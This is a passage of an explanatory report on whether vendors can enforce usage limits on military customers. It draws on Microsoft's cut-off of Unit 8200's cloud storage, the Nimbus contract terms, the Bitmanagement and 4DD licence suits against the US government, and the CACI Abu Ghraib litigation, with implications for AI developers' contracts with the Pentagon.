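Seven weeks passed between the article and the cut-off. Microsoft could hardly have disabled a military customer's services without first checking the story, but the check was public and gave the unit time to leave. Cutting off service ended Microsoft's part in the storage and probably made the surveillance more expensive for a while, though there is no evidence that it stopped it.

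### Why Microsoft could act, and what it has changed since

Microsoft could enforce its terms mainly because it ran the servers, so it could disable a subscription without the ministry's cooperation or a court order. Anthropic could not shut off the Claude models that the Pentagon had already deployed, though OpenAI may be able to shut off its own models because its deployment is cloud-only. Microsoft's policy also covers software on an army's own machines, but the company can't detect or stop a breach there.

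It also needed evidence from outside. Employees' concerns and press reports had prompted the first review, which found nothing. Pressure grew when an engineer interrupted Nadella's speech at the company's annual conference in May, and again in July, when 60 investors asked for a review of how Microsoft monitors customers who misuse its AI. Their shares were worth $80 million, or about 0.002% of the company. The second review took place under this pressure, but it also had leaked documents and named locations to work from, and it led to the cut-off within weeks.

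The New Arab reports that a dozen Microsoft employees were fired or arrested after protests over the company's work for Israel.

The inquiry formally ended in June 2026, when Microsoft announced stricter checks before it signs national security contracts, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026). Microsoft also promised to review periodically how customers' projects change, and it has opened an anonymous channel for employees to report suspected misuse. The channel is probably the most useful of these changes, since it could bring the company information that in 2025 came from a newspaper. But it depends on employees trusting a company that had recently fired protesters.

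Outsiders still know little about the findings. In May 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, joined Amnesty International and three other organisations in asking Microsoft to publish them. EFF notes that reports of the firing of Microsoft's general manager in Israel appeared soon afterwards. Microsoft released only its own short summary, which does not mention staff departures at the Israeli subsidiary. In August the organisers of a protest camp at Microsoft's headquarters were still calling on the company to cut all ties with the Israeli military, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026).

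### What the Nimbus contract reportedly forbids

Israel had seen the risk of a cut-off years earlier. In 2021 the government hired Google and Amazon to provide cloud and AI services for its ministries, security services and military units. The contract was worth $1.2 billion and had an initial term of seven years. In October 2025 the same three news organisations reported on leaked Finance Ministry documents, including a finalised version of the contract. The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink*, which republishes the +972 article, describes two unusual demands.

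The first bars Google and Amazon from restricting how Israel uses their products, even if a use breaks their terms of service or their policies later change. A company that cut off service would face a lawsuit for breach of contract and heavy financial penalties. Officials had worried that employees, shareholders or foreign courts might push the companies to withdraw. In one document, they warned that the companies might "decide that a certain customer is causing them damage" and stop selling to it.

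The second demand applies when a foreign court orders a company to hand over Israeli data and forbids it to tell Israel. The company must then send Israel a coded payment within 24 hours. The amount is based on the country's telephone dialling code, so an American order would mean 1,000 shekels and an Italian one 3,900. If even the code would reveal too much, the company pays 100,000 shekels. Officials noted that the payments "might collide" with US law. Legal experts told the Guardian that they could violate gag orders, though several thought the scheme might obey the letter of the law. A usage clause normally limits the customer, but this one would make the vendor help the customer learn about investigations a court wanted to keep secret.

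According to a Finance Ministry analysis, Israel may "make use of any service" as long as it doesn't break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. These terms closely resemble the "any lawful use" clause, with the customer's own law as the standard. A use that violated Dutch law or a treaty would still be within the contract if Israeli law allowed it.

Google and Amazon deny wrongdoing. Google called it "false" to imply that it was involved in illegal activity, and Amazon said it has no processes for getting around confidentiality obligations on binding orders. They were less direct about the ban on restrictions. Google declined to say which demands it had accepted, but said it had been clear about "the terms of service and acceptable use policy that govern" the contract. Amazon said it does not discuss customers without their consent and cannot see their workloads. Israel's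 Finance Ministry denied that it compels companies to break the law. It also said that both companies have "stringent contractual obligations" that protect Israel's vital interests, and that the agreements are confidential.

### The same kind of policy with the opposite effect

Google's published policy and the leaked terms can both be genuine. A government memo from 2021 says that the companies agreed to "subordinate" their terms of service to the contract. If so, the policy applies only where it doesn't conflict with the contract. The Intercept also reported in 2024 that "adjusted" policies govern Nimbus instead of Google's general cloud terms. So Google's statement that customers must follow its acceptable use policy may be accurate but reveal very little to the public about what Israel is allowed to do.

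If Unit 8200 had stored its recordings with Google instead of Microsoft, and the Guardian had published the same story, Google could have searched its billing records and emails as Microsoft did, and might have found similar evidence. Google's policy forbids customers to use its cloud to violate other people's legal rights. Microsoft then disabled the unit's subscriptions. If the leaked terms are accurate, Google would have breached its contract by doing the same, however clearly the unit had violated the policy.

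The contract could not physically stop Google from switching off the servers, but it made enforcing Google's terms expensive. The servers' location also matters. Google and Amazon built data centres in Israel for Nimbus, within reach of Israeli courts, whereas most of the military data in Microsoft's case was in the Netherlands.

The ban probably also affected who won the contract. Google and Amazon reportedly beat Microsoft partly because they accepted Israel's conditions. A large customer can therefore avoid enforceable limits by choosing vendors that give them up. Israel could reportedly then turn to Amazon to store the data that Microsoft would no longer hold.

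On 16 November 2026 the Guardian reported that the Israeli military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs to an Amazon data centre in early 2024 to analyse images of Palestinians with facial recognition, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition*. Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition* notes that the leaked documents do not establish whether people reviewed the matches or whether the tool decided any arrest. The army declined to comment, and Amazon repeated that it cannot see customers' workloads.

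Microsoft's inquiry weakens that answer, because it showed that a cloud company can learn a good deal from what a customer buys and what the company's own engineers write to each other, without opening the customer's files. Amazon presumably knows how much facial recognition each customer pays for. But if the Nimbus terms cover this work, Amazon would gain little from looking, because it could not restrict the use.

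Google's employees have less leverage than Microsoft's because Google's contract forbids the company to enforce its own terms. Protests at Microsoft pushed the company to use a power it had, whereas Google's employees would have to persuade theirs to pay penalties or to refuse such terms in the next contract. In October 2026 the Israeli news site Ynet reported that a group of staff at Google's DeepMind division had resigned over sales of AI for military use, and that others were leaving. They said that oversight was inadequate and that colleagues were afraid criticising the company would hurt their careers.

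### Whether a company should decide

The "no vendor veto" argument applies here as much as it does at the Pentagon. One can object that Microsoft should not have judged an army's intelligence work. It withdrew a tool during a war, based on its own reading of its terms, and no court reviewed the decision. The officers who credited the archive with preventing attacks would say that the company had put Israeli lives at risk. The Israeli army says that it follows international law and that its agreements with companies are legally supervised.

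Smith answered that "Microsoft is not a government or a country" and that, like every company, it decides what products and services to offer. Microsoft refused to store the calls but did not forbid Israel to record them, and the unit was free to move them elsewhere, which it reportedly did. The argument from elections is also weaker here, because Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank cannot vote for the government whose army was recording their calls.

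The answer works best when the customer has alternatives, because a sole supplier's refusal would amount to a veto. Stopping a service that an army already depends on is also more serious than declining to sell it, which is a good reason for notice periods and for checks before signing. Microsoft's new pre-contract reviews may reduce how often it has to withdraw later.

But a company that is free to decide what it sells is also free to sell without limits. Google and Amazon used that freedom when they accepted Israel's terms, and Microsoft may choose differently with another customer. Microsoft is one of the eight companies in the Pentagon's agreements of 1 May, and the public doesn't know whether it could suspend the Pentagon's access as it suspended Unit 8200's. President Trump's June memorandum tells agencies to rule out such suspensions.

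## A software licence the Navy exceeded

When Microsoft found that Unit 8200 had broken its terms, it could disable the unit's subscriptions because it ran the servers. A vendor whose software runs on the military's own computers usually has to sue for money. The best-documented claim of this kind was brought against the US Navy by Bitmanagement Software, a small German company that makes programs for viewing 3D models. The Navy installed one of these programs on more than 429,000 computers while it held 38 licences for that version. Bitmanagement sued for $596 million and, eight and a half years later, ended up with $154,400.

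### How 38 licences became 429,604 copies

The program, BS Contact Geo, displayed the models in SPIDERS 3D, a Navy system that lets engineers look around bases in virtual reality. According to the Federal Circuit's *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* (2021), the Navy bought 119 licences between 2006 and 2012, each for one computer, through an American reseller called Planet 9 Studios.

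Bitmanagement normally controlled copying by making each user contact the company for a key. The Navy explained that this would not work on its secure network, so the company supplied keys that worked on any machine. In 2011 the Navy offered instead to control use by installing the program widely and capping the number of people running it at once with Flexera, a licence manager on its own server. Bitmanagement agreed by email, hoping the usage figures would justify more sales. The two sides exchanged drafts of a formal agreement but never signed one.

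The roll-out began in July 2013, but the control never worked properly. The program had two parts, a desktop application and a browser plug-in, and Flexera tracked only the desktop application. The usage reports the Navy sent Bitmanagement in February 2014 covered only that part. In 2015 the Navy turned Flexera off for the desktop application too, according to the Court of Federal Claims in *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. USA* (2022). Bitmanagement sued in July 2016, and the Navy removed the program two months later.

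### Why the Navy lost

The Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the government, ruled for the Navy in 2019. It found that Bitmanagement's emails and conduct had given the Navy an implied licence to copy the program across the network. Bitmanagement appealed to the Federal Circuit, which agreed in February 2021 that the licence existed but held that the Navy had not complied with it.

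The judges had to decide whether the Flexera term was a covenant or a condition. A licensee who breaks a covenant, which is a promise, can be sued for breach of contract, while one who ignores a condition infringes copyright, because a condition limits the permission to copy. Courts presume that a term is a covenant unless the parties clearly meant otherwise. The judges found that this term was a condition, because no sensible company would let a customer make unlimited free copies without Flexera tracking. The government objected that Bitmanagement had supplied software Flexera could not monitor. The judges replied that only the Navy was in a position to check, and that if monitoring was impossible, the Navy could not lawfully have made the copies.

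Bitmanagement had sold through Planet 9 and had no express contract with the United States, so it needed to win its copyright claim. An AI developer whose model reaches the military through an integrator such as Palantir is in much the same position.

### From $596 million to $154,400

| Stage | Basis | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint, 2016 | List price of $1,067.76 per copy | $596,308,103 |
| Company's claim after the 2021 ruling | 600,000 copies at $259 | $155,400,000 |
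| Company's claim in the last appeal | 429,567 copies at $200 | $85,913,400 |
| Award in 2022, upheld in 2025 | 597 users at $200, plus 100 shared licences at $350 | $154,400 |

The award, which excludes a separate sum for the delay, comes to about 36 cents for each infringing copy. The Federal Circuit had told the trial judge, Edward Damich, to base the award on the Navy's actual use of the program, not the number of installations. To do this, he estimated what the two sides would have agreed in a hypothetical negotiation in July 2013, just before the infringement began. He concluded that the Navy would have had the stronger bargaining position, because Bitmanagement's revenue was falling by about half that year and the Navy was one of its most important customers. He added that he could have found a price of $10 per copy, or about $4.3 million, if the Federal Circuit's instruction had not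 ruled it out.

The Federal Circuit upheld the award in *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* on 7 January 2025, eleven and a half years after the copying started.

The result can reasonably be defended. The Navy's logs recorded no more than 36 users on any day, within its 38 licences, and a copy that nobody opens loses Bitmanagement little money. Bitmanagement also never gave the court a calculation based on anything except the number of copies.

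But the Navy had no access records for the plug-in and was missing a year of records for the desktop application. Damich relied on the logs of SPIDERS 3D, which covered two of the three years, and filled in the missing year with the busier of the other two. Because the Navy had broken the condition, the Federal Circuit had given it the burden of proving actual use, so in practice the Navy supplied most of the evidence about how much it owed.

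### Money, and no order to stop

Under 28 U.S.C. 1498(b), as reproduced by the U.S. Copyright Office, a copyright owner's "exclusive action" against the government for infringement is a suit for compensation in the Court of Federal Claims. The owner cannot get a court order to make an agency stop. The rule is rooted in eminent domain, the government's power to take property and pay for it, so an agency that infringes is in effect taking a licence and paying for it afterwards.

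The statute also covers contractors who infringe with the government's authorisation or consent. A developer therefore could not use copyright law to stop Palantir from running its model in a way the Pentagon had approved, though it could still sue Palantir for breach of contract. According to the text on FindLaw, the statute does not apply to claims that arise in a foreign country, so Damich left out 21 copies on the Navy's overseas network. That exclusion cost Bitmanagement very little, but it could matter a great deal to a vendor whose model the military runs at a headquarters in Germany.

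A more recent case involved far more money. In 2013 the company 4DD licensed software called TETRA to the Pentagon, which wanted to connect military and veterans' health records. The government left TETRA's built-in monitoring off because it posed a risk to secure networks, and took responsibility for checking its own compliance. Its main contractor then made thousands of unauthorised copies, according to the Federal Circuit's *4DD Holdings, LLC v. United States* (2026). While the two sides were negotiating payment for the excess, an official ordered the deletion of every copy at a government test centre. The government then paid about $1.7 million for 168 excess licences for one TETRA component. The Court of Federal Claims later found that the excess for that component was more than 290,000, and its opinion in *4DD Holdings, LLC v. USA* described officials who "tried to hide the infringement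 by destroying evidence".

4DD sought more than $5 billion. The trial court awarded about $12.7 million and separately ordered the government to pay $1.1 million for destroying evidence. In July 2026 the Federal Circuit vacated part of the award and sent the case back. It held that the trial court had wrongly used hindsight by considering the Pentagon's later cancellation of the project, and had wrongly awarded $150,000 as a penalty for wilful infringement, because courts cannot impose punitive damages on the government under section 1498. The law firm Wiley warns licensors in *Federal Circuit Vacates $12.7M Software Infringement Award Against Government* (2026) that compensation depends on a hypothetical negotiation that "the government is often well-positioned to win". 4DD has asked for a rehearing, according to Mealey's *Software Makers* (2026).

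### Contract claims and other transaction agreements

A vendor with a direct contract under the FAR can also use the Contract Disputes Act by sending a written claim to the contracting officer, who manages the contract for the agency. If the officer rejects the claim, the vendor can appeal to a board of contract appeals or sue in the Court of Federal Claims. Under the standard disputes clause, the vendor has to keep performing in the meantime. If it stops work and later loses the dispute, the government can treat it as in default.

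The claim must also state its basis and, if it seeks money, a definite sum. In the Federal Circuit's *HEALTHeSTATE, LLC v. US* (2026), a medical software company accused the government of misusing its software to support Army veterinarians. The company lost its contract claim because it had not clearly stated the basis and the amount, according to Bloomberg Law's *Software Company Loses Bid to Revive Contract, Copyright Claims* (2026), which quotes the court on its "varied calculations and open-ended amounts". A vendor complaining about forbidden surveillance would find it even harder to name a figure. It could instead ask the contracting officer to interpret the clause, without naming a sum, and challenge the answer in court. This may be the best use of the Act for a usage clause, because a ruling on what "surveillance" means would guide later conduct.

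The Act does not cover other transaction agreements, such as the Pentagon's 2025 deals with the AI companies. The parties to one of these agreements might negotiate a process that lets the vendor appeal to a more senior official at the same agency or take the dispute to an outside arbitrator. If the agreement has no such process, the vendor would first have to persuade a court that it can hear the case.

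Section 1498 applies whatever the type of agreement, so a vendor could still bring a copyright claim. But that claim is weaker when the military has used the software for a forbidden purpose than when it has made an extra copy. In a 2010 case about software that played World of Warcraft automatically, the Ninth Circuit held that breaking a licence condition infringes copyright only if the breach involves a right that copyright protects, such as copying. Running a forbidden surveillance search on a properly installed model may not infringe copyright. If the model runs on the vendor's cloud, the military makes no copy of it.

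### The government's special powers

The government has several powers that ordinary customers lack, which further weaken the vendor's position. If it ends a contract for convenience, the vendor can usually recover payment for work done and the reasonable costs of stopping, but not the profit it expected from the rest of the contract. An agency that dislikes a usage clause can therefore end the contract at a fairly predictable cost.

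Under many contracts, officials can also order changes within the general scope of the work, and the contractor must comply and settle the price later. The standard terms for commercial products instead require both sides to agree to changes in writing, and other transaction agreements give the government the power to order changes only if the parties include it. Even where officials have this power, they probably could not use it to delete a usage limit, because the limit belongs to the licence and not to the work the agency ordered.

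The Defense Production Act, which Defense Secretary Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, goes further by letting the president make a company put defence orders ahead of its other work. Congress must periodically renew the Act's main powers. The Commerce Department's rules allow a supplier to reject such an order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale. A vendor could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms, and the government could reply that national defence cannot depend on a company's policy. No court has settled whether the Act can compel a developer to provide a model without its restrictions.

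Federal law also overrides some of a vendor's standard terms. A Pentagon rule in force since 1 February 2026, the Office of the Assistant Secretary of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27*, directs contracting officers to buy commercial software under the licences customarily offered to the public, unless those licences are "inconsistent with Federal procurement law" or do not meet users' needs. A ban on surveillance does not obviously conflict with procurement law, but the vendor's means of enforcing it often do. For example, under standard terms the GSA adopted in 2018, a licensor that believes an agency is in breach must keep performing while it pursues a claim. A contract can therefore include a vendor's ban without allowing the vendor to cut off a customer who violates it.

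Under the same Pentagon rule, officers are not to require vendors to give up rights in commercial software, except by mutual agreement. That is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's order, issued three weeks earlier, to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. Officials could argue that a vendor who signs has agreed to the term. The rule also does not cover other transaction agreements.

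### What a forbidden search would be worth

If the military ran a model on a classified network under a contract that bans mass surveillance of Americans, and an analyst used it for 10,000 forbidden searches, the vendor would have to find out before it could enforce the ban. The Navy kept telling Bitmanagement that it was installing the company's program widely, but Anthropic could not see how the military was using Claude.

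Even if a tip reached the vendor, the vendor would need records that only the government holds, and the government could refuse to produce them as state secrets. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), a dispute over a cancelled stealth aircraft, the Supreme Court held that when such secrets prevent a court from deciding a contract dispute, it should leave both sides where they stood before the suit. A vendor seeking damages would therefore get nothing.

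The vendor would also have trouble showing a loss. If the Pentagon ran 10,000 searches at ten cents each, it has already paid the $1,000 bill. The breach would mainly hurt the vendor's reputation, and the vendor might also lose customers and employees who relied on its promise. Courts seldom award damages for that kind of indirect loss in contract cases.

A hypothetical negotiation would not help much either. This method estimates what the Pentagon would have paid for permission to run the searches, and it assumes that the two sides would have reached a deal, even though Anthropic refused to sell that permission. The price would probably be low, because other companies accept all lawful uses. In 4DD's case, a cheaper program that could do some of the same work counted against the company, and the Federal Circuit approved of that reasoning.

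Even a generous award would go to the vendor and not to the Americans in the search results.

### Terms that could improve the vendor's position

In *4 Lessons For Contractors From The Bitmanagement Saga*, Wilson (2025) advises software companies to negotiate their terms carefully and make sure they can enforce them. An AI vendor could easily improve its contract by stating that the licence exists only while the military respects the usage limits. The limits would then be express conditions, so the vendor would not have to rely on emails, as Bitmanagement did. This wording would not remove the Ninth Circuit's objection or help with a model in the cloud.

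The parties could also agree in advance on a sum for each breach, so the vendor would not have to prove its loss. Courts enforce such terms if the sum is a reasonable estimate of harm that is hard to measure, but not if it is a penalty. Officials generally cannot commit money that Congress has not appropriated, so the total would need a cap. A large buyer might treat the sum as the price of breaking a term. Even so, someone in the department would have to approve each payment, and there would be a record of the breach.

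A right to suspend service is stronger because it can stop the use, but the Pentagon is unlikely to accept it after President Trump's June memorandum. A narrower right might be easier to negotiate. It would let the vendor suspend a single account or function, after giving notice, once an arbitrator with a security clearance had found a breach. The rest of the military would keep the model, so a commander would not lose it during an operation.

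Inspection would probably help most, since the other remedies depend on someone discovering the breach. The contract could require the military to keep logs for several years and let a cleared inspector examine them. The inspector would tell the vendor only whether the military had broken a limit, which would address much of the objection to showing a company secret intelligence work. The parties could also agree to presume a breach if the logs are missing. Courts already draw conclusions against a party that destroys evidence, as the trial court did against the government in 4DD's case. But Bitmanagement had to rely on an estimate because the Navy had never kept some of the records.

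## Interrogators under contract at Abu Ghraib

The Iraqis abused at Abu Ghraib prison in 2003 and 2004 had no contract to sue under, unlike Bitmanagement, which had a licence to rely on when the Navy copied its software. The US Army had hired some of the prison's interrogators from CACI, a company based in Virginia, and legal scholars have since debated whether a better contract would have restrained these interrogators.

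### Interrogators bought as computer staff

By August 2003 the Army urgently needed interrogators in Iraq. It had expected a quiet occupation and was not ready for the number of prisoners it took. The military's only contracting office in the country was busy buying water trucks and portable toilets. So the Army went through an Interior Department office in Arizona that charges a fee to make purchases for other agencies, according to *Interagency Contracting* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

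The Interior office already had an ordering agreement with CACI, set up in 1998 under a GSA contract for information technology. Over eight months it used this agreement to place 11 orders worth more than $66 million. Six were for interrogation, screening and other intelligence work, and five were for logistics.

The technology contract had no job title for an interrogator, so CACI chose titles whose hourly rates would cover its pay, overheads and profit. It classed an interrogator as a "Senior Functional Analyst" and a screener, who questions new prisoners to decide which to interrogate, as a "Training Specialist". The Interior contracting officer had doubts and asked CACI to explain the titles, but the orders went ahead without the legal review that Interior's policy required. Interior's inspector general and the GSA later found that 10 of the 11 orders fell outside the contract. Government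 Executive (2004) reported that Interior had bought interrogators for commanders in Cuba in the same way.

CACI objected that the orders fit the contract and that the auditors had given too little weight to the war. GAO replied that wartime conditions might well have justified buying without competition, but that officials had not used the procedures for doing so. The choice of contract probably mattered to the prisoners as well, because officials had no reason to include terms on the treatment of detainees in a contract for computer services and would have had to write them into each order.

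### What the orders required, and who checked

The job descriptions covered "screening/interrogation of detainees at established holding areas", debriefing personnel and writing intelligence reports, according to *Contracting intelligence* by the Center for Public Integrity, which obtained the orders. Interrogators had to coordinate with the military police and military intelligence units on site. Neither the Army nor CACI required formal training in military interrogation. The Army's inspector general found that 35% of the 31 interrogators CACI sent to Iraq had no such training, while the others had been military interrogators. Officials told the inspector general that a training programme existed, but its records began only in May 2004, after the photographs of abuse had appeared around the world.

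CACI's chief executive, Jack London, insisted that all his employees met the contract's requirements. He said in Government Executive's *CACI chief defends company's interrogation work* (2004) that the company had picked them from more than 1,600 résumés. The Army's inspector general agreed that they met the criteria, but the criteria were weak and CACI had helped to write them. Its employees proposed the first list of requirements and drafted statements of work, one of which GAO found in the official files on CACI's letterhead. GAO blamed officials for leaving this work to the company and did not accuse CACI of bad faith.

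The Army was also supposed to supervise the work through contracting officer's representatives, who check on site that a contractor does what the government pays for. In all but one case, Interior sent these representatives their letters of appointment months late or never. Most did not know what the job involved, and they signed CACI's invoices without verifying the hours. None worked at Abu Ghraib. A CACI interrogator who had worked there told the auditors he'd had no contact with the representative, and a military interrogator said the contractors mainly dealt with CACI's own site manager. In February 2004, six months after the first orders, the Army's chief of contracts in Iraq was still asking Interior for the contract number.

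Major General Antonio Taguba, who led an early Army investigation, did not understand until several weeks into it that civilians were questioning prisoners. He testified years later that he and his staff had heard people mention CACI but thought they were saying "khaki", according to Newsday's *Retired general's testimony links private contractor to Abu Ghraib abuses*.

Major General George Fay later investigated and concluded that the lack of monitoring had contributed to the problems with the contractors, according to Government Executive's *Bad to Worse* (2004). He also advised the Army's lawyers to consider asking the Justice Department to prosecute three CACI employees.

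Poor contracting cannot be the whole explanation, because soldiers who answered to the military chain of command abused prisoners too. A CACI screener told investigators that new arrivals received a "down and dirty" briefing on the interrogation rules and signed them. "There was no doubt in my mind on what constituted abuse of detainees," he said in a statement published in ACLU's *Fay Report Annex* (2004). He had an obvious interest in defending his own training, but if he was right, some contractors knew the rules and no one at the prison would enforce them.

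### Can a contract carry public duties?

The US Constitution mostly limits what the state does, and treaties on human rights and war mostly bind states, so some of their protections can disappear when the government hires a company to do an official's job. Jody Freeman, a law professor at Harvard, also saw an opportunity in such contracts. In *The Contracting State* (Freeman, 2001), she predicted growing pressure on government contracts to absorb the public norms of fairness, rationality and accountability. She later called this process "publicization". In *Extending Public Accountability Through Privatization* (Freeman, 2006), she wrote that companies accept public duties as "the price of access to lucrative opportunities".

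Freeman's argument depends on a buyer that sets conditions. The Army had the leverage to do so, with $66 million to spend on a company that was keen to sell, but it was in a hurry and asked for very little. This doesn't refute Freeman, who describes what contracts might do, but it suggests that the pressure she predicted is uneven. Laura Dickinson, a law professor who has written extensively on military outsourcing, compared national security contracts with those that state governments use for health care, prisons and education, and found the national security terms "strikingly vague", according to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Outsourcing National Security*. One likely reason is that patients and parents can complain to local officials or newspapers, while detainees in Iraq could not.

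Dickinson (2006), in *Public Law Values in a Privatized World*, examined the Iraq contracts that were public and found "serious deficiencies". She argued that outsourcing had gone too far to reverse and proposed nine kinds of contract term to make it more accountable:

- duties taken from international law, such as the prohibition of torture
- training requirements
- monitoring by officials and independent outsiders
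- performance benchmarks
- accreditation by an independent body
- self-evaluation by the contractor
- a government right to take over a failing contract
- public participation in designing the contract
- protection for whistleblowers, and a right for the people affected to enforce the terms

Dickinson did not think these measures would solve everything, but she expected them to be at least as effective as international law, which is poorly enforced. Governments were slow to take the advice. Calderai (2010) surveyed contracts from the early occupation and concluded that states used none of the methods contract law offers to make private military companies comply better with international law. Dickinson also pointed out that in 2007, when guards from the security company Blackwater killed 17 Iraqis in a Baghdad square, the company's contracts still included little about training in the use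 of deadly force.

The Abu Ghraib record supports Dickinson on training, since an explicit training requirement would have excluded about a third of CACI's interrogators or forced the company to teach them. It gives less support on monitoring. Existing rules already required a trained representative and monthly reports, and federal regulations called for close oversight of contracts that, like this one, paid by the hour. Officials ignored all of these requirements and might have ignored another monitoring clause too.

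Steven Schooner, a procurement scholar, takes roughly that view. In *Contractor Atrocities at Abu Ghraib* (2005), he asked for more resources for contract administration and blamed purchasing offices that are funded by fees. GAO's evidence supports him. The Interior office's business grew from $609 million in 2002 to more than $1 billion in 2004, and the office advertised its CACI agreement to other agencies as a way to buy quickly without competition. In April 2003, internal reviewers rated the office "highly effective" after speaking to its satisfied customers, even though they knew it skipped legal reviews because those took too long.

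Dickinson can reply that outside monitors would not depend on the buyer's staff. Abu Ghraib had a similar monitor in the Red Cross, which had access to the prison under the Geneva Conventions. Its delegates visited in October 2003 and complained about the treatment they saw, but they had no power to stop it. An outside monitor needs someone with authority who will act on its complaints.

Martha Minow, also at Harvard, worried more than Freeman about how little control remains over contractors. In theory, public oversight and the market both hold contractors accountable. Minow (2005), in *Outsourcing Power*, argues that military contractors often escape both because agencies do not check their work and award contracts without competition. CACI closely fits her description. Interior placed the orders without seeking rival bids, and the company was missing from the Army's lists of Iraq contracts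 when the Center for Public Integrity first published them in October 2003. After the scandal, the government ended the improper orders, but the Army gave CACI new contracts for intelligence work, again without competition, and extended them into 2005.

Gillian Metzger, a constitutional scholar at Columbia, pointed out in 2003 that courts apply the Constitution to a private company only when the government closely controls what it does. Contractors with wide discretion therefore escape constitutional limits, while closely supervised ones may have to obey them, even though the government could be held responsible in those cases anyway. Metzger thought courts should ask instead whether the government had kept adequate checks on the power it handed over. Under the usual test, the Army's neglect of its contractors at Abu Ghraib would have made a constitutional claim against CACI harder, though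 it is doubtful that the Constitution protected Iraqi prisoners in Iraq even against soldiers.

### Why the prisoners could not sue on the contract

Dickinson's last proposal, to let the people affected enforce the terms, addresses a rule of contract law that also matters for AI. An outsider can enforce a contract if the parties meant to give that person the right to do so, as when someone buys life insurance for a spouse. Lawyers call such a person an intended third-party beneficiary. Nearly all government contracts benefit the public in some way, and few companies would sign one if every member of the public could sue. Courts therefore presume that the public benefits only incidentally, and they look for clear evidence that the parties intended otherwise.

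The Supreme Court made such suits harder in *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011). Drug companies that want Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, to cover their products must sign an agreement with the federal health department that caps the prices they charge certain clinics. A California county that ran some of these clinics sued Astra and eight other manufacturers for overcharging. The Court unanimously ruled against the county. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg reasoned that the agreements contained no negotiated terms and merely repeated the companies' duties under a statute. Congress had left enforcement to the health department and given the clinics no right to sue, so they could not sue under the agreements instead.

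The price cap was at least meant to benefit the clinics. The Army hired CACI to get information out of the prisoners, and a court would have struggled to find that either side intended the prisoners to be able to enforce the orders. Dickinson's clause would settle the question by stating that intention explicitly. But an agency has to agree to the clause, and a contractor that faces lawsuits from detainees will want a higher price or legal protection.

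An American whose records turn up in a forbidden search by an AI model faces the same obstacle. Like the agreements in *Astra*, OpenAI's published terms largely refer to existing law, so a court could say that Congress has already decided who may sue over those rules. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance went further than the law, which makes *Astra* a weaker precedent. But a plaintiff would still have to show that Anthropic and the Pentagon meant to let people outside the contract enforce the ban, and nothing public suggests that they did.

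### Al Shimari v. CACI

The detainees relied instead on tort law, which does not require a contract between the parties. In 2008 several of them sued CACI in Virginia, bringing 20 claims, some under state law and some under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in federal court over violations of international law. The state-law claims proved very difficult to pursue. In a separate Abu Ghraib case, *Saleh v. Titan* (2009), the D.C. Circuit held that such claims against contractors working within the military's combat operations would interfere with the conduct of war.

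After 16 years and five appeals, two claims remained under the 1789 statute, one for conspiracy to commit torture and one for conspiracy to commit cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fourth Circuit Affirms $42 Million Jury Verdict in Abu Ghraib Case*. The jury in the first trial, in April 2024, could not reach a unanimous verdict. In November a second jury awarded each of the three remaining plaintiffs $3 million in compensatory damages and $11 million in punitive damages. The $42 million total was nearly two-thirds of the value of CACI's 11 orders.

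At trial, CACI argued that the Army had controlled the company's interrogators and should answer for them, under a rule about employees whom one employer lends to another. The plaintiffs' lawyers pointed out that the contract made CACI responsible for supervising its own staff. The prisoners could not enforce that term, but it was still useful evidence about who was in charge.

The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, upheld the verdict by two to one in March 2026. Three months later, in *Cisco Systems v. Doe*, a case about different plaintiffs, the Supreme Court ruled that courts cannot allow suits over modern human rights abuses under the 1789 statute unless Congress authorizes them. The only exceptions are the wrongs that eighteenth-century lawmakers had in mind, which were piracy and violations of safe-conducts or the rights of ambassadors.

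The plaintiffs argued that CACI's conduct was comparable to piracy because the company had pursued profit through cruelty, without its government's authority and in a place no foreign state controlled. The Fourth Circuit had called the defendants "modern-day pirates" in March, but on 28 August it rejected the argument in a short opinion and ordered the lower court to dismiss the case (Transnational Litigation Blog, *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I*, 2026). The plaintiffs' lawyers say the dismissal is without prejudice, so the men may in principle sue again (Center for Constitutional Rights, *Following Radical Supreme Court Ruling, Appeals Court Strikes Down Historic Verdict*, 2026). It is unclear what law they could use, because the main federal statute on torture suits covers individuals who act for a foreign nation, and CACI is an American company.

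On 30 November the lawyers announced that the three men had asked the Supreme Court to restore the verdict. They say that *Cisco* still allows some cases, including theirs (Center for Constitutional Rights' *Iraqis Tortured at Abu Ghraib Ask Supreme Court to Restore Historic Verdict* (2026)). The justices accept very few such petitions.

*Astra* and *Cisco* concern very different laws, but the Court reasoned similarly in both that Congress decides who may sue and judges should not create that right themselves. A usage clause written without Congress therefore gives the people it is supposed to protect very little basis for suing.

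In *Torture and Contract* (2006), Dickinson suggested that using contractors might hinder legal accountability less than people assumed. By 2012, however, she was writing that the soldiers who abused prisoners at Abu Ghraib had faced courts-martial, while no contractor had been held to account for the same events. In *Outsourcing Covert Activities* (2012), she blamed gaps in criminal jurisdiction, weak enforcement and difficulty gathering evidence. For 21 months, the jury's verdict was the main exception to this lack of accountability.

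### What changed afterwards

Officials and Congress responded to the scandal with several measures, some written into contracts and some into statutes.

| Date | Who acted | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| June 2004 | Interior Department | A memo forbidding its contracting officers to buy interrogation services for anyone |
| October 2004 | Congress | Wider criminal jurisdiction over contractors who support the military abroad |
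| October 2004 | Congress | An order that contractors who deal with detainees receive training in the Geneva Conventions, which became a standard clause in 2005 |
| 2005 | Pentagon | A standard clause for contractors who accompany forces abroad |
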